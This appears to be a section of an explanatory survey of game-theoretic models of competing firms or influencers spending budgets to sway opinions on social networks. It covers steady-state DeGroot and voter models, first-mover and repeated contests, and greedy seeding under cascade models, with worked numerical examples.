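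## When competitors keep up their influence

So far, we have assumed that competitors spend their money once and then let the audience's opinions circulate. Many real campaigns keep advertising while people talk. A person's value to a competitor then depends on how much every rival is spending and on whom, so a competitor can no longer compute fixed network values and then divide its budget.

An opinion can be traced back through the people who passed it on. If competitors advertise only at the start, the trail runs back through the audience for as many steps as the contest lasted. If they advertise at every step, the trail ends at the first person who copied the opinion directly from a competitor. Heavier advertising makes the trails shorter, so the competitors' spending also affects how far each person's influence reaches.

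### The steady state

*Multiagent Social Influence* (Tumu, Vasile and colleagues, 2025) adds competitors to the DeGroot model as outside sources whose opinions never change. Each person gives a total weight of 1 to the people in their row of the influence matrix M, including themselves, and gives each competitor a weight equal to what that competitor spends on them. The model then scales all these weights down to sum to 1. A competitor that spends one unit on someone therefore gets as much weight from them as everyone in their row combined.

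Suppose firm A spends a(i) on person i and firm B spends b(i). Let x(i) be i's support for A, from 0 to 1. Opinions stop changing when, for everybody,

(1 + a(i) + b(i)) · x(i) = a(i) + Σⱼ M(i,j) x(j).

In matrix form, x = (I + T − M)⁻¹ a, where I is the identity matrix and T is a diagonal matrix of the competitors' total spending on each person. With more than two competitors, the same formula gives each one's support if its own spending replaces a. Initial opinions don't affect x as long as everyone hears from some competitor, directly or through others. In the voter model, x(i) is the long-run chance that i sides with A. The audience never reaches a lasting consensus, because both firms keep winning people back.

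In this example, two people each give half their attention to themselves and half to the other. The table shows how much total support A gains per unit of spending when it spends its first cent.

| B's spending on persons 1 and 2 | A's gain per unit on person 1 | A's gain per unit on person 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 and 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 and 0 | 1 | 3 |

When B moves all its money to person 1, person 2 becomes twice as good a target for A. When B then doubles its spending on person 1, A's return on both people falls, because person 2 hears more of B's message through person 1.

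After A has spent more, its return on an extra unit for person i is z(i) · (1 − x(i)). Here z(i) is the sum of column i of (I + T − M)⁻¹ and measures how far an opinion introduced through i spreads, while 1 − x(i) is the support from i that A doesn't yet have. A rival's spending on i lowers z(i) but raises 1 − x(i), so it can make i a worse or better target for A.

### Meeting or avoiding a rival

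Suppose B spends its whole budget on person 1. The table shows how much of its own budget A should spend on the same person.

| A's budget compared with B's | A's best share for person 1, if B spends 1 | The same, if both budgets are tiny |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 35% | 25% |
| Equal | 59% | 50% |
| Double | 71% | 62.5% |

A poor competitor does better to spend most of its money where the rival is absent. A rich competitor soon wins most of person 2's support, so most of the support it still lacks is person 1's.

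Romero Moreno, Chakraborty and Brede (2021), in *Shadowing and shielding*, find the same pattern in the voter model on larger networks. They call targeting the same people as a rival *shadowing*, and targeting those people's neighbours *shielding*. For small budgets, they derive an approximate formula for the best reply to a rival whose spending is fixed. A competitor with the larger budget should spend more on the people its rival spends more on, and one with the smaller budget should spend less on them. If the budgets are equal, the rival's choices don't affect the best reply. On the two-person network, the formula gives the last column of the table. *Speaking of Opinions*, a 2026 comparison of models of opinion manipulation, repeats the result and notes that the competitors could be social media bots.

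They also computed best replies on a network of 1,133 email users. When an equally funded rival targeted 16 people at random, the best reply gave money to all but nine users. Of those it funded, 111 got an above-average amount and the others each got almost the same modest amount. Letting the competitor vary the amounts typically raised its support by 5 to 10%, compared with the best plan that gave every chosen person the same amount. The gain was smaller when the rival spread its money over more than 100 people. The best plans favoured users with many ties when amounts couldn't vary, but when they could, shadowing and shielding explained the plans much better than the number of ties did.

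### Equilibrium without random bids

When competitors keep up their influence, one more cent wins only slightly more support, so a fixed plan can be safe. On the two-person network, for example, an even split is the best reply to a rival's even split. In a Blotto contest, by contrast, a rival who bids one cent more takes the whole prize, so competitors have to hide their bids.

Romero Moreno and colleagues report that, in general, the only equilibrium in fixed plans is to target everybody equally, hubs included. This result depends on what a dollar buys. In their model, a dollar spent on someone counts for as much as one tie of strength 1, so a person with many ties is harder to sway, which cancels the advantage of that person's wider reach. In Tumu and colleagues' model, a dollar buys the same share of attention from a hub as from a leaf, so it is better spent on the hub.

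The steady-state equation gives the equilibrium for two equally funded competitors under this second rule. With a budget of B each and n people, each competitor spends

B/n + (v(i) − 1)/2

on person i, where v(i) is i's network value after one step when everyone has an intrinsic value of 1. This holds as long as none of the amounts is negative. On the five-person star, the one-step values are 2.2 for the hub and 0.7 for each leaf.

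| Budget of each competitor | Spent on the hub | Spent on each leaf | Hub's share of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 80% |
| 10 | 2.6 | 1.85 | 26% |
| 100 | 20.6 | 19.85 | 21% |

When budgets are small, opinions pass through many people before anyone listens to a competitor, so it is worth spending the whole budget on the hub. The network hardly matters when budgets are large, because nearly everyone then listens to the competitors directly.

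At these amounts, A can't gain by moving a little money from one person to another. Moving a lot doesn't help either, because A's support has diminishing returns in every direction. B's support is the sum of the chances of all the trails that end at B. Each chance is a product of fixed copying weights and terms such as 1/(1 + total spending on i), one for each person the trail passes through. These products are convex functions of A's spending, so their sum is too. A's support is whatever B doesn't have, so it is concave, which means that a plan no small change can improve is the best plan overall.

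### Firms that split the audience

*Competitive Targeted Advertising over Networks* (Bimpikis, Ozdaglar and Yildiz, 2016) is the most detailed study of sustained advertising by two firms. Each firm wants to be the brand people think of first. At every step, a person receives one message, which comes from a randomly chosen contact with probability α and from advertising with probability 1 − α. A person's awareness of firm A is the fraction of all their messages so far that favoured A. The probability that a contact's message is about A equals that contact's own awareness of A.

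An advertising message favours A with probability h(a, b), where a and b are the two firms' spending on that person. The main example is

h(a, b) = aᵏ / (aᵏ + bᵏ + δ),

where k sets how quickly returns grow and δ stands for the *status quo*, which may be an established brand that doesn't target anyone or simply people's tendency to forget. Neither firm can take the whole market, and one firm's gain may come from the status quo instead of the rival.

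Whatever people knew at the start, A's average awareness settles at

(1/n) Σᵢ (1 − α) c(i) h(a(i), b(i)).

The *absorption centrality* c(i) is the sum of column i of (I − αM)⁻¹, with M as before but without self-loops. (The paper defines M with columns that sum to 1, which would make everyone equally central, but its examples use rows that sum to 1.) Each trail ends at a firm or the status quo with probability 1 − α at every step, and c(i) counts how often trails pass through i on average.

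Multiplied by 1 − α, this centrality is an average of the network values over all target times that gives earlier times more weight. On a star of five people without self-loops, with α = 1/2, the hub is worth 2 and each leaf 0.75, the same values as for Ana and her friends in the opening example. The values don't swing even without self-loops, because the target time is now random.

The centralities don't depend on spending, because the firms always get the same share of people's attention, 1 − α. A rival's spending on a person changes only the return on spending on that person. This places the model between the one-off contest, where values are fixed, and Tumu and colleagues' version, where spending on one person can change everyone's reach.

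Whether equally funded firms target the same people depends on h. If each extra dollar spent on a person does less than the one before, as in the formula above with k of at most 1, the firms match each other's spending on every person in every equilibrium. If k is above 1, a small campaign does almost nothing and returns increase at first, so each firm wants to concentrate its money.

With k = 2, δ = 1 and budgets of 1, a firm that spends its whole budget on someone its rival ignores gets half of the advertising messages that person receives. If both firms spend everything on the same person, each gets a third. A firm should therefore leave the best target to its rival if the second-best is worth at least two thirds as much. Bimpikis and colleagues prove that when k is above 1 and enough people are nearly as central as the most central one, there is no equilibrium in fixed plans where both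 firms spend alike, but there is one where they divide the audience. For k = 2 and δ = 1, their proof needs at least four such people, although dividing the audience can be an equilibrium with fewer.

In the paper's example, eleven people form two connected stars, one hub with five leaves and the other with four. When α is one half, the hubs have centralities of 4.96 and 4.26, and the leaves about 1.4. In one equilibrium, firm A spends everything on the first hub and firm B spends everything on the second. In another, each firm independently picks the first hub 69% of the time and the second otherwise.

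| | Average awareness of A | Average awareness of B |
|---|---|---|
| Each firm takes one hub | 11.3% | 9.7% |
| Both firms pick a hub at random | 8.7% | 8.7% |

Even the firm with the lesser hub prefers the division, because firms that choose at random pick the same hub 57% of the time. In a contest without a status quo, the firms couldn't both gain. The division would also hold if one firm had to commit first. But it can be quite unequal. For k of at least 1.5, δ = 1 and large enough audiences, some networks have an equilibrium in which one firm gets 1.5 times as much awareness as its equally funded rival.

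### Paying more than the audience is worth

Bimpikis and colleagues then let the firms choose their budgets, at a constant cost per unit of advertising and with k = δ = 1. They compare the resulting spending with what a single firm would spend, which would also maximise the two firms' combined profit. The table applies their formulas to one person. The first column is that person's contribution to average awareness if only one firm sent them messages, divided by the cost of a unit of advertising. Profits are in the same units.

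| Value relative to cost | Spending by one firm alone | Combined spending by two rivals | Profit of one firm alone | Combined profit of two rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1.73 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 2 | 4.34 | 4 | 2.97 |
| 16 | 3 | 7.90 | 9 | 6.30 |

Rivals overspend because each counts the attention it takes from the other as a gain, although the two together gain nothing from it. Excess spending on a person grows faster than that person's value, so a network with a few very central people leads to more waste than one with the same total value spread evenly. For example, two people with ratios of 10 and 10 together attract 5.38 units of excess spending, while two with ratios of 16 and 4 attract 5.63. Waste here means the firms' loss, and the model doesn't measure whether the audience is better or worse off.

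The firms still earn at least as much as they would if both had to advertise to everybody equally. In Zubcsek and Sarvary's model, firms can lose from targeting because consumers who hear from both compare prices. The awareness model has no prices, and targeting lets the firms take more of the market from the status quo.

### One target each

In *Strategic influence in social networks*, Grabisch, Mandel and colleagues study two competitors who hold fixed, opposite opinions and may differ in strength. Each competitor links to one person in a DeGroot network to try to pull the average opinion towards its own. Grabisch and colleagues ask when this zero-sum game has an equilibrium in which neither competitor randomises.

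Applying the steady-state equation to the star shows why there may be none. If both competitors have a strength of 1, meaning that each influences its target as much as all the target's contacts combined, both should choose the hub. If one moved to a leaf, its average support would fall from 50% to 24%.

Suppose A still has a strength of 1 but B has a strength of 10. If both choose the hub, A gets only 9% and can raise this to 14% by moving to a leaf. B then does best to follow A to that leaf, which pushes A back to 9%. But with B on a leaf, A can return to the hub and get 68%, so B has to go back there too. The weaker competitor keeps avoiding the stronger one, as in the budget example above, and the stronger keeps following. Each can target only one person, so they can't end this cycle by spreading their money and have to choose at random.

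### Many competitors

With more than two competitors, how hard the game is to solve depends partly on when the money takes effect. In *Scalable Equilibrium Computation in Multi-agent Influence Games on Networks* (Christia, Curry and colleagues, 2021), any number of competitors spend once, before people start to influence one another. Opinions then follow the *Friedkin-Johnsen model*, in which each person's new opinion at every step is a weighted average of their initial opinion and their neighbours' current opinions. People can therefore go on disagreeing forever, and a one-off payment has a lasting effect because it changes the initial opinion, which is included in the average at every step.

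If person i starts with a support of p(i) for a competitor who spends a(i), the spending changes this support to

(p(i) + a(i)) / (1 + total spending on i by all competitors).

The opinion of someone evenly divided between two firms moves from 0.5 to 0.75 if one firm spends a unit on them, and to 0.83 if it spends a second unit. Each person's effect on the final opinions is fixed, as in the earlier sections, but the firm that spends more on a person no longer wins them completely.

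Christia and colleagues prove that there is an equilibrium in which no competitor randomises if the competitors' payoffs add up to a constant and each payoff is a convex, non-decreasing function of the final support. If the payoffs are also strictly increasing and continuous, and everybody starts with some support for every competitor, there is only one such equilibrium. When payoffs are proportional to support, a computer can find an equilibrium in polynomial time. The proof uses the same kind of diminishing returns as before. Each competitor's payoff is convex in its rivals' spending, and since the payoffs add up to a constant, it must be concave in the competitor's own spending.

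Hubs needn't be worth more than other people in this model. If every tie is equally strong in both directions, the audience's total final support for a competitor equals its total initial support after the spending, so everyone has a network value of exactly 1. A hub reaches more people, but their own initial opinion counts for less against so many neighbours.

Tumu and colleagues say their model differs from this one mainly in timing, because in theirs spending acts at every step. The resulting best-reply problem seems easier to solve than they suggest. They describe it as non-convex, which would mean that a solver could get stuck on a plan that is only locally best, and they rewrite it as a *difference-of-convex program*, a type of non-convex problem with specialised solvers. But the argument about trails works for any number of rivals, and it shows that a competitor's objective in their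 model is concave in its own spending, as Romero Moreno and colleagues state for their two-competitor version. The problem is nonlinear, but a locally best plan is also the best overall. The good behaviour that Christia and colleagues found may therefore extend to sustained influence.

Solving the problem quickly is still useful. Tumu and colleagues' method repeatedly replaces the objective with a linear approximation. On average, its improvement over a random plan was within 7% of a general nonlinear solver's. It was also the only one of four methods to finish within 2,000 seconds on networks of 900 and 1,000 people. The nonlinear solver produced no answers for networks of more than 100 people.

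They also examined where the money goes on 100 random networks of 100 people each, with a budget of 0.5. They ranked people by *eigenvector centrality*, which is high for those connected to others who are themselves central. Spending was flat and low across the lower nine tenths of the ranking and rose steeply in the top tenth. This plan scored 0.500 on the competitor's objective, which measures how far the audience's opinions lean towards its own, compared with 0.423 for spending in proportion to centrality. Similarly, on the star, a competitor with a small budget spends it all on the hub instead of dividing it in proportion to value.

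However, the opponents in these experiments allocated their budgets at random. The results therefore describe good responses to random opponents, not equilibria, and an opponent that also optimised could change both the scores and the targets. Optimising helped most when every competitor had a budget of about 0.1. It helped much less when each had 10, because the opponents' random allocations made up more of what people heard at the larger budget.

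### When the most central person is not the main trouble spot

So far, competitors have been able to aim at one person at a time. *Competitive One-Step-Ahead Control of Friedkin–Johnsen Networks* (Gentil and Bhaya, 2026) studies competitors whose messages reach several people in fixed proportions, as a regional broadcaster's might. Each competitor has a desired opinion for every person. At each step, it chooses how hard to push and in which direction, considering only how far the next opinions will be from its goals and a penalty that rises with the square of the push. This game has exactly one equilibrium at every step, even when the competitors' goals conflict.

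One example, published in August 2026, has three people. Competitor A's messages reach them with strengths of 1, 0.5 and 0.2, and B's with 0.2, 0.8 and 1. Both competitors want everyone at an opinion of 0.5, except for one person, whom A wants at 1 and B at 0. The table shows what happens when each person in turn is the one they disagree about. The shift is the straight-line distance between the final opinions and those reached without the disagreement. The extra cost is the amount by which the competitors' combined cost in one step, starting from 0.5, exceeds the minimum possible.

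| Person they disagree about | Share of long-run influence | Shift in the final opinions | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 0.346 | 0.201 |
| 2 | 43% | 0.318 | 0.179 |
| 3 | 33% | 0.340 | 0.183 |

Person 2 is by far the most influential, yet a disagreement about person 2 distorts opinions least. Solving the equations for this case gives final opinions of about 0.68, 0.40 and 0.26 for persons 1, 2 and 3, so the people the competitors agree about move further than the one they disagree about. A's push on person 2 mostly affects person 1, and B's affects person 3 most. Finding where a conflict will do most damage therefore requires knowing whom each competitor's messages reach as well as who influences whom.

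The differences are small, and the example sets everyone's attachment to their initial opinion to zero, which makes it a DeGroot network. In another example on the same network, A wants person 1 to have an opinion of 1 and everyone else 0, while B wants person 3 at 1 and everyone else at 0. At the equilibrium, competition raises A and B's combined one-step cost by 16.8%.

### Choosing how extreme to be

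Competitors may also be able to choose what they say. In *The Battling Influencers Game* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), each competitor has a true target and picks a position to promote, and a single receiver forms a weighted sum of all the positions. The game sets no budget and no extra penalty for extreme positions.

Suppose two competitors can each promote any position from 0 to 6, and the receiver takes the average. If their targets are 2 and 5 and they promote them honestly, the receiver ends up at 3.5. The first competitor would rather promote 0, which lowers the average to 2.5, and the second would then respond by promoting 6. This is the equilibrium, and it leaves the receiver at 3, which neither wanted. If the targets are instead 1 and 2, the first competitor promotes 0 and the second promotes 4, so the receiver ends up at 2. The second competitor gets what it wants, but only by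 promoting a position on the other side of the range's midpoint from its target.

Wu and colleagues prove that if all the targets differ, at most one competitor stops short of the limit in any equilibrium without randomising. If one does, the receiver ends up at that competitor's target. On a network, the audience as a whole acts like the single receiver, because its average opinion in the steady state described above is a weighted average of the competitors' positions, with weights that depend on their spending. Competitors that have already divided their budgets therefore gain by exaggerating.

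Wu and colleagues apply the model to AI value alignment, where people supply preference data to train an AI system and may exaggerate their views to offset one another. In a simulation, two data providers with true positions of −0.1 and 0.3 exaggerated to the limits of −1 and 1, and the position the system learned moved from 0.103 to 0.024.

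## When one competitor moves first or the contest repeats

Suppose firm A has $1,000 to spend on the star and divides it in proportion to long-run network value, bidding $385 for the hub and $154 for each leaf. Firm B has the same budget but sees A's bids before making its own. B can therefore use Masucci and Silva's reply to a fixed allocation, which is to give up someone of little value and outbid A for everyone else. It bids nothing for one leaf, $386 for the hub and $155 for each of the other three leaves. This costs $851 and wins 11/13 of the value, or 85%. If neither firm saw the other's bids, each could secure half. B can win an even larger share in a large audience, as in Masucci and Silva's example, where it gives up the least valuable 5% and wins the other 95%.

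B would win more of the value than A even with a much smaller budget. For $541, it can win the hub and one leaf, which together hold 54% of the value. If both firms bid at the same time, $541 would win at most 27%. When A bids in proportion to value, B can buy any share of the value for about the same share of A's budget, so seeing A's bids first roughly doubles what a poorer competitor can win.

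A can limit its losses by putting all its money on the hub. B then takes the four leaves for almost nothing, and A keeps 5/13 of the value, or 38%. No other allocation that B can see in advance does better, because if A bids on any leaf, B can abandon that leaf and win everything else.

B's advantage comes from seeing the bids themselves. If A draws them from the equilibrium distribution and keeps them hidden, it still secures half.

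### When a visible bid helps

A competitor sometimes gains by revealing part of its allocation. In *Strategically revealing intentions in General Lotto games* (Paarporn, Chandan and colleagues, 2021), a leader first places a binding, public bid on one or more prizes. The rival either matches the bid and takes the prize or withdraws from it. Both then compete for the remaining prizes with hidden bids that must stay within their budgets only on average.

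If the competitors agree on the values, the poorer one never gains by committing first. The richer one sometimes does, but only by bidding more than the rival's whole budget, which forces the rival to withdraw. The table shows this for a leader with $1,000 on the long-run star.

| Rival's budget | Leader's share with all bids hidden | Leader's share after outbidding the rival's whole budget on the hub |
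|---|---|---|
| $300 | 85% | 86.8% |
| $400 | 80% | 79.5% |
| $800 | 60% | 46.2% |

Against a rival with up to half the leader's budget, the commitment benefits the leader if the hub's value share exceeds the ratio of the rival's budget to the leader's. On this star, the rival must have less than $385. Against a richer rival, the commitment uses up money the leader needs for the leaves.

A poorer competitor can gain by committing money first if the two sides value people differently. It commits to someone it values highly and its rival doesn't, and the rival prefers to save its money. Paarporn and colleagues show this for two prizes. Such a game can have several equilibria. In one of their examples, committing first improves on the second-best equilibrium by up to 20%, but it usually improves on the best one by at most 1%, so its main use is to avoid a bad equilibrium.

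A third competitor can also make commitment worthwhile. In *When showing your hand pays off*, Chandan, Paarporn and Marden (2020) study a rival who fights two competitors over separate sets of prizes. A public commitment by one of the two can lead the rival to move resources to its contest with the other, even though the two never cooperate.

### An incumbent defending its customers

In their 2015 paper on defensive allocation, Masucci and Silva give the first move to an incumbent that already dominates the market. The incumbent expects a challenger and commits its budget. The challenger then sees the allocation and responds.

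A firm's chance of winning a customer is its share of the spending on that customer, so outbidding the incumbent by a dollar hardly changes anyone's choice. If the firms agree on people's relative values, both should spend in proportion to network value, whether they move together or in turn. When the highest bid won, A lost 85% of the audience by spending $385 on the hub and $154 on each leaf. The same allocation now secures half the audience against any reply from a challenger with the same budget.

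Network value can greatly change whom the incumbent defends. Suppose all the revenue comes from the hub and the contest lasts one step. Without influence, an incumbent with $1,000 would spend it all on the hub. With influence, the hub is equally likely to copy any of the five people, including itself, so the incumbent should spend $200 on each, even though the four leaves will never buy anything. If all the revenue comes from the leaves instead, the incumbent should spend $500 on the hub and $125 on each leaf.

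Moving first becomes an advantage when the firms disagree about people's relative values. Masucci and Silva simulate an audience of 100,000 people in two equal communities. The challenger values everyone at 10, while the incumbent values one community less than the other. The table shows the solution to their model when the incumbent values each person at 1 in one community and 19 in the other, and both firms have a budget of 200,000.

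| | Both firms move at once | Incumbent moves first |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent's spending on the less valued community | 1% | 17% |
| Challenger's spending on the same community | 19% | 45% |
| Incumbent's profit | 524,000 | 586,000 |

The incumbent raises its profit by 12% by moving first and defending people it hardly values. If it left them undefended, the challenger could win them for almost nothing and spend the rest of its budget on the valuable community. Some defence leads the challenger to spend more on them, leaving less for that community.

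The gain from moving first is larger for a poorer incumbent. It is about 15% when the incumbent has half the challenger's budget and about 6% when the incumbent has twice the challenger's budget. The gain almost disappears if the firms' values are closer. If the incumbent values the two communities at 5 and 15, it is only about a quarter of a percent.

Influence also reduces this gain over time, because it brings the firms' value shares together. In a long enough contest on a connected graph, the order of moves no longer matters. Committing therefore benefits an incumbent mainly when the contest is short or few ties link the communities.

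### When the leader can shape the network

An incumbent may also have some control over who influences whom, as a party leader does when assigning members to committees. *Influence and Counter-influence in Networks* (Bravard, Durieu and colleagues, 2025) studies this case. An influencer pays to create ties between people and to win some of them over. A counter-influencer sees both choices and then pays to win over others. People combine their own initial opinion with the average opinion of their neighbours, then vote. In the main version, the influencer needs every vote, and anyone approached by both players sides with the influencer.

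An earlier version of the paper, *When Influencers Compete on Social Networks* (2020), gives an example with 28 people who put three quarters of the weight on their neighbours' opinions. The counter-influencer can approach 20 of them. The influencer needs to approach only four if it links these four to one another and attaches six of the remaining people to each.

Even if the counter-influencer wins all six people attached to one of the four, the other three of that person's nine neighbours still side with the influencer. Those three and the person's own opinion carry exactly half the weight, which in this model is enough for the influencer to keep that person's vote. Each of the other 24 people listens to only one of the four, and that neighbour's opinion outweighs their own. The counter-influencer can't change any vote, so it spends nothing.

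This protection depends on who wins the people both sides approach. If the counter-influencer does, a star is a poor choice for the influencer, because capturing the hub turns every leaf. The influencer then needs a more symmetrical network, often one in which everyone has the same number of ties, and can't win if the counter-influencer can approach enough people. In the 2025 version, the influencer needs fewer resources if a majority is enough to win. If people influence one another for several rounds before the final vote, approaching one person can be enough in the right network.

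### A defender who answers each message

*The Effect of Network Topology on the Equilibria of Influence-Opinion Games* (Bayiz, Amini and colleagues, 2025) studies a contest in which the competitors choose messages instead of bids. An adversary wants to move people's opinions towards a target, and a defender wants to keep them where they started. Opinions are points on a plane. In each round the adversary publishes a message at one point, and the defender sees it and answers with another message.

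People mostly see messages close to their own opinion and pass them on to people who think like them. Messages from the two sides cancel out when they reach the same person. Each person then moves towards one of the messages, more likely the one that reached them more strongly, while their original opinion pulls them back. Since similar people interact more, these changes in opinion also change the network for the next round.

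Solving this game exactly for thousands of people is impractical, so Bayiz and colleagues group people with similar opinions into clusters and treat each cluster as one person. They split a cluster when its members form two camps and merge clusters that overlap. They then approximate the changes in opinion with linear equations. Because the players' cost functions are quadratic, each player faces a *linear-quadratic regulator* problem, a standard control problem with a known solution. Each player solves it assuming that the opponent reasons one level less deeply. This reasoning goes up to ten levels, and the defender gets the last reply. The players follow their plans for a short time, observe the actual opinions and plan again.

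Bayiz and colleagues run experiments on 3,000 simulated people and a Facebook network of 4,038. They vary how similar two people must be to interact, from tight local groups to an audience where almost everyone interacts equally with everyone else. The adversary does worst at the two extremes, because messages in very local networks don't travel far enough to build a large following and no starting point has an advantage in nearly complete ones. With moderate connectivity, the adversary can win over a nearby cluster and use it to move others.

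On the simulated network, increasing connectivity first splits the audience into two camps, then lets the adversary attract most people, and finally brings opinions back towards where they started. Connecting isolated groups could therefore help a manipulator.

The evidence for this pattern is limited because the method finds only approximate, local solutions and the Facebook results fluctuate. The Facebook users' "opinions" are positions that a graph-drawing algorithm assigned, not measured views. The experiments also vary the network but not the order of moves, so they don't show how much the defender gains by moving second.

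### Choosing new targets in every period

In *Strategic Influence in Social Networks*, two competitors each choose one person to influence and keep that target permanently. In *Dynamic competition over social networks* (Mandel and Venel, 2020), both can choose a new target every period. Opinions follow the DeGroot model, with each competitor's fixed opinion added to what its current target hears. The competitors care about average support over all people and all periods.

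The competitors may not know how long the contest will last. A game has a *uniform value* if one competitor has a single strategy that secures at least almost that value in every sufficiently long contest, and the other has a single strategy that stops the first from getting noticeably more in any of them.

Mandel and Venel prove that the game has a uniform value if, after some fixed number of steps, everyone's opinion depends on everyone's initial opinion. A connected network with one self-loop meets this condition. The value exists whatever the competitors can see of each other's moves, and it does not depend on the initial opinions. The proof compares two audiences that start with different opinions but face the same sequence of targets. Over each block of periods, the largest difference between their opinions shrinks by at least a fixed proportion, so the initial opinions hardly affect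 a long-run average. A patient competitor can therefore take a good strategy for one long block and repeat it.

Two equally strong competitors can each secure average support of 50%. If one is stronger, it gets more, but the weaker one still has some influence. For example, with an audience of one person and strengths of 3 and 1, support for the stronger competitor settles at 75%.

Good strategies depend on the shape of the network. Suppose people stand in a ring and each listens only to the person on their left. If equally strong competitors can see each other's moves, each should target the person who listens to the rival's previous target. This stops the rival's opinion from spreading and secures half in a contest of any length. If they can't see each other's moves, a fixed sequence of targets is unsafe when the ring has at least three people and the contest lasts at least three periods,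 so the competitors have to randomise.

On a star network where everyone is equally easy to influence, equally strong competitors should both target the hub, whatever the other has done, in every period except the last, when the choice takes effect too late to matter. This plan is safe even if the rival knows it, unlike a fixed allocation in a Blotto contest.

The best target can also change as the contest nears its end. Suppose a director has three managers who listen only to the director, and each manager has ten employees who listen only to that manager. If opinions have one step left to spread, a manager's opinion reaches ten people and the director's reaches three. With two steps left, the director's opinion reaches 33. So a competitor should target the director first and switch to a manager near the end. Mandel and Venel construct larger trees in which the best target similarly moves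 down one branch, even when a rival is competing for the same people.

If both competitors have only slight, equal influence and everyone is equally easy to influence, a simpler strategy is nearly optimal in a very long contest. Both competitors keep targeting the person with the highest eigenvector centrality, which here equals the long-run value share.

Mandel and Venel used a search algorithm on random networks to see how often switching targets helps. They looked for a sequence of targets that would beat every rival who keeps a single target, and found one in 56% of runs with 10 people, 33% with 25 and 11% with 50. The algorithm may have missed some sequences, especially in larger networks, so the true percentages could be higher. The decline may also mean that larger networks more often have one person whom both competitors should always target.

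Competitors can sometimes also choose when to spend. In *Competitive influence maximization in voter dynamics*, Cai, Gerding and Brede (2025) study how to spread a limited budget over the course of a contest instead of spending it all at the start.

### Deciding which timing fits

A contest counts as simultaneous if neither competitor can see the other's allocation in time to respond, even if one spends its money weeks earlier. This may be the case with private discounts, whereas public advertising may give the rival a chance to respond if it still has money to spend before people choose. A competitor counts as the leader only if the rival can see its allocation in time to respond and the leader can't withdraw or change that allocation afterward. If both can keep responding until the target time, a repeated game is a better model.

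Past spending can help show whether one competitor moved first. In a contest where the highest bid wins, a competitor who saw its rival's bids will have skipped a few people and bid slightly more than the rival for the rest. If neither saw the other's bids, one competitor's bids should not help predict the other's among people with the same network value. Comparing people of equal value matters because both competitors tend to bid more for valuable people even when they act independently.

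A competitor that is still unsure whether its rival will see its bids can compare what each strategy guarantees. On the long-run star with equal budgets, the randomised equilibrium strategy guarantees half the value if the bids stay hidden but only 2/13 if the rival sees them. Putting everything on the hub guarantees 5/13 either way. The competitor should therefore randomise unless it thinks the chance that the rival will see its bids is more than one in three.

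## When adoption spreads by contagion and is permanent

In the voter model, people can switch between firms until the target time. That suits a choice of supermarket better than a purchase that is expensive to reverse. Carnes, Nagarajan and colleagues (2007), in *Maximizing Influence in a Competitive Social Network*, give two examples of competition over such purchases: Blu-ray against HD DVD, and Nintendo's Wii against Sony's PlayStation 3. In these markets, people start without either product, adopt one through the influence of their contacts and keep it.

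A competitor's *seeds* are the people it recruits at the start. In the *independent cascade model*, everyone who adopts a product gets one chance to persuade each contact who hasn't adopted yet, and succeeds with a probability that depends on the tie between them. In a *threshold model*, each person adopts once the combined influence of contacts who have adopted reaches that person's random threshold. Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos (2015) treat both models in an expanded version of their 2003 paper.

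### Why people no longer have fixed values

Suppose Ana's four friends also listen to Ben, and Ana and Ben don't influence each other. If either adopts a product, he or she has a one-in-two chance of persuading each friend. A firm that recruits only Ana expects three customers, Ana and two of the friends, and it expects the same number if it recruits only Ben. If it recruits both, it expects five customers instead of six, because there is a one-in-four chance that both would have persuaded the same friend, who still buys only once.

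Ben's value to firm A also depends on whom its rival has recruited. Suppose firm B has recruited Ana, and friends whom both Ana and Ben persuade choose between the firms at random. Ben is then worth more to firm A than if it had recruited Ana itself, but less than if neither firm had.

| Who has Ana | Customers that recruiting Ben adds for firm A |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 3 |
| Firm B | 2.5 |
| Firm A | 2 |

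No single number for Ben fits all three rows, so he has no fixed network value. In the voter model, tracing an opinion back always led to one person, but tracing a friend's adoption back can lead to Ana, to Ben, to both or to neither. When it leads to both, the second seed adds nothing for that friend. Seeding someone also adds nothing if they would have adopted anyway after hearing from another seed.

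Fast programs for large networks use these sets of possible origins. They pick people at random, trace everyone who could have started each person's adoption, and calculate the fraction of these sets that contain at least one seed. Ansari, Dadgar and colleagues (2019) explain in *Competitive Influence Maximization* that multiplying this fraction by the size of the audience gives an estimate of the expected number of adopters.

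The pattern in which Ben adds less when the firm already has Ana is called *submodularity*. Let σ(S) be the expected number of adopters from a set of seeds S. Then σ is submodular if

σ(S ∪ {v}) − σ(S) ≥ σ(T ∪ {v}) − σ(T)

for every person v and any two sets of seeds S and T, where T contains everyone in S and possibly others. With S empty, T containing only Ana, and v being Ben, the inequality is 3 ≥ 2.

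### Recruiting one person at a time

Finding the best set of seeds is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every network. But because of submodularity, a simple *greedy* method always achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible result. The firm recruits the person who would bring the most adopters, then the person who would add the most to that total, and so on until it runs out of budget.

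To see why, suppose the firm can recruit k people. At any stage, adding all k members of the best set would close the gap between the firm's current result and the best possible one. By submodularity, the gains from adding each member alone add up to at least that gap, so some member would close 1/k of it or more. The greedy choice does at least as well. After k choices, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the original, which is below 1/e, or about 37%. In practice the firm must estimate σ by simulation, which lowers the guarantee slightly.

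*Competitive Influence Maximization in Social Networks* (Bharathi, Kempe and Salek, 2007) extended this guarantee to a firm that knows its rival's seeds. In the paper's model, successful recommendations take a random time to arrive, and people adopt whichever product reaches them first. Greedy recruitment wins at least 63% as many adopters as the best possible choice of seeds would.

Carnes and colleagues found the same guarantee for a follower that knows whom its competitor recruited and hides its own plans until launch. They consider two rules for how people choose. The seed rule applies when the product is available only from the original seeds, and people pick one of the nearest seeds at random. Otherwise the contact rule applies, and people copy a random contact among those nearest to a seed. Suppose someone has two contacts, one who got product A from two seeds and one who got product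 B from a single seed. This person picks A with probability 2/3 under the seed rule and 1/2 under the contact rule.

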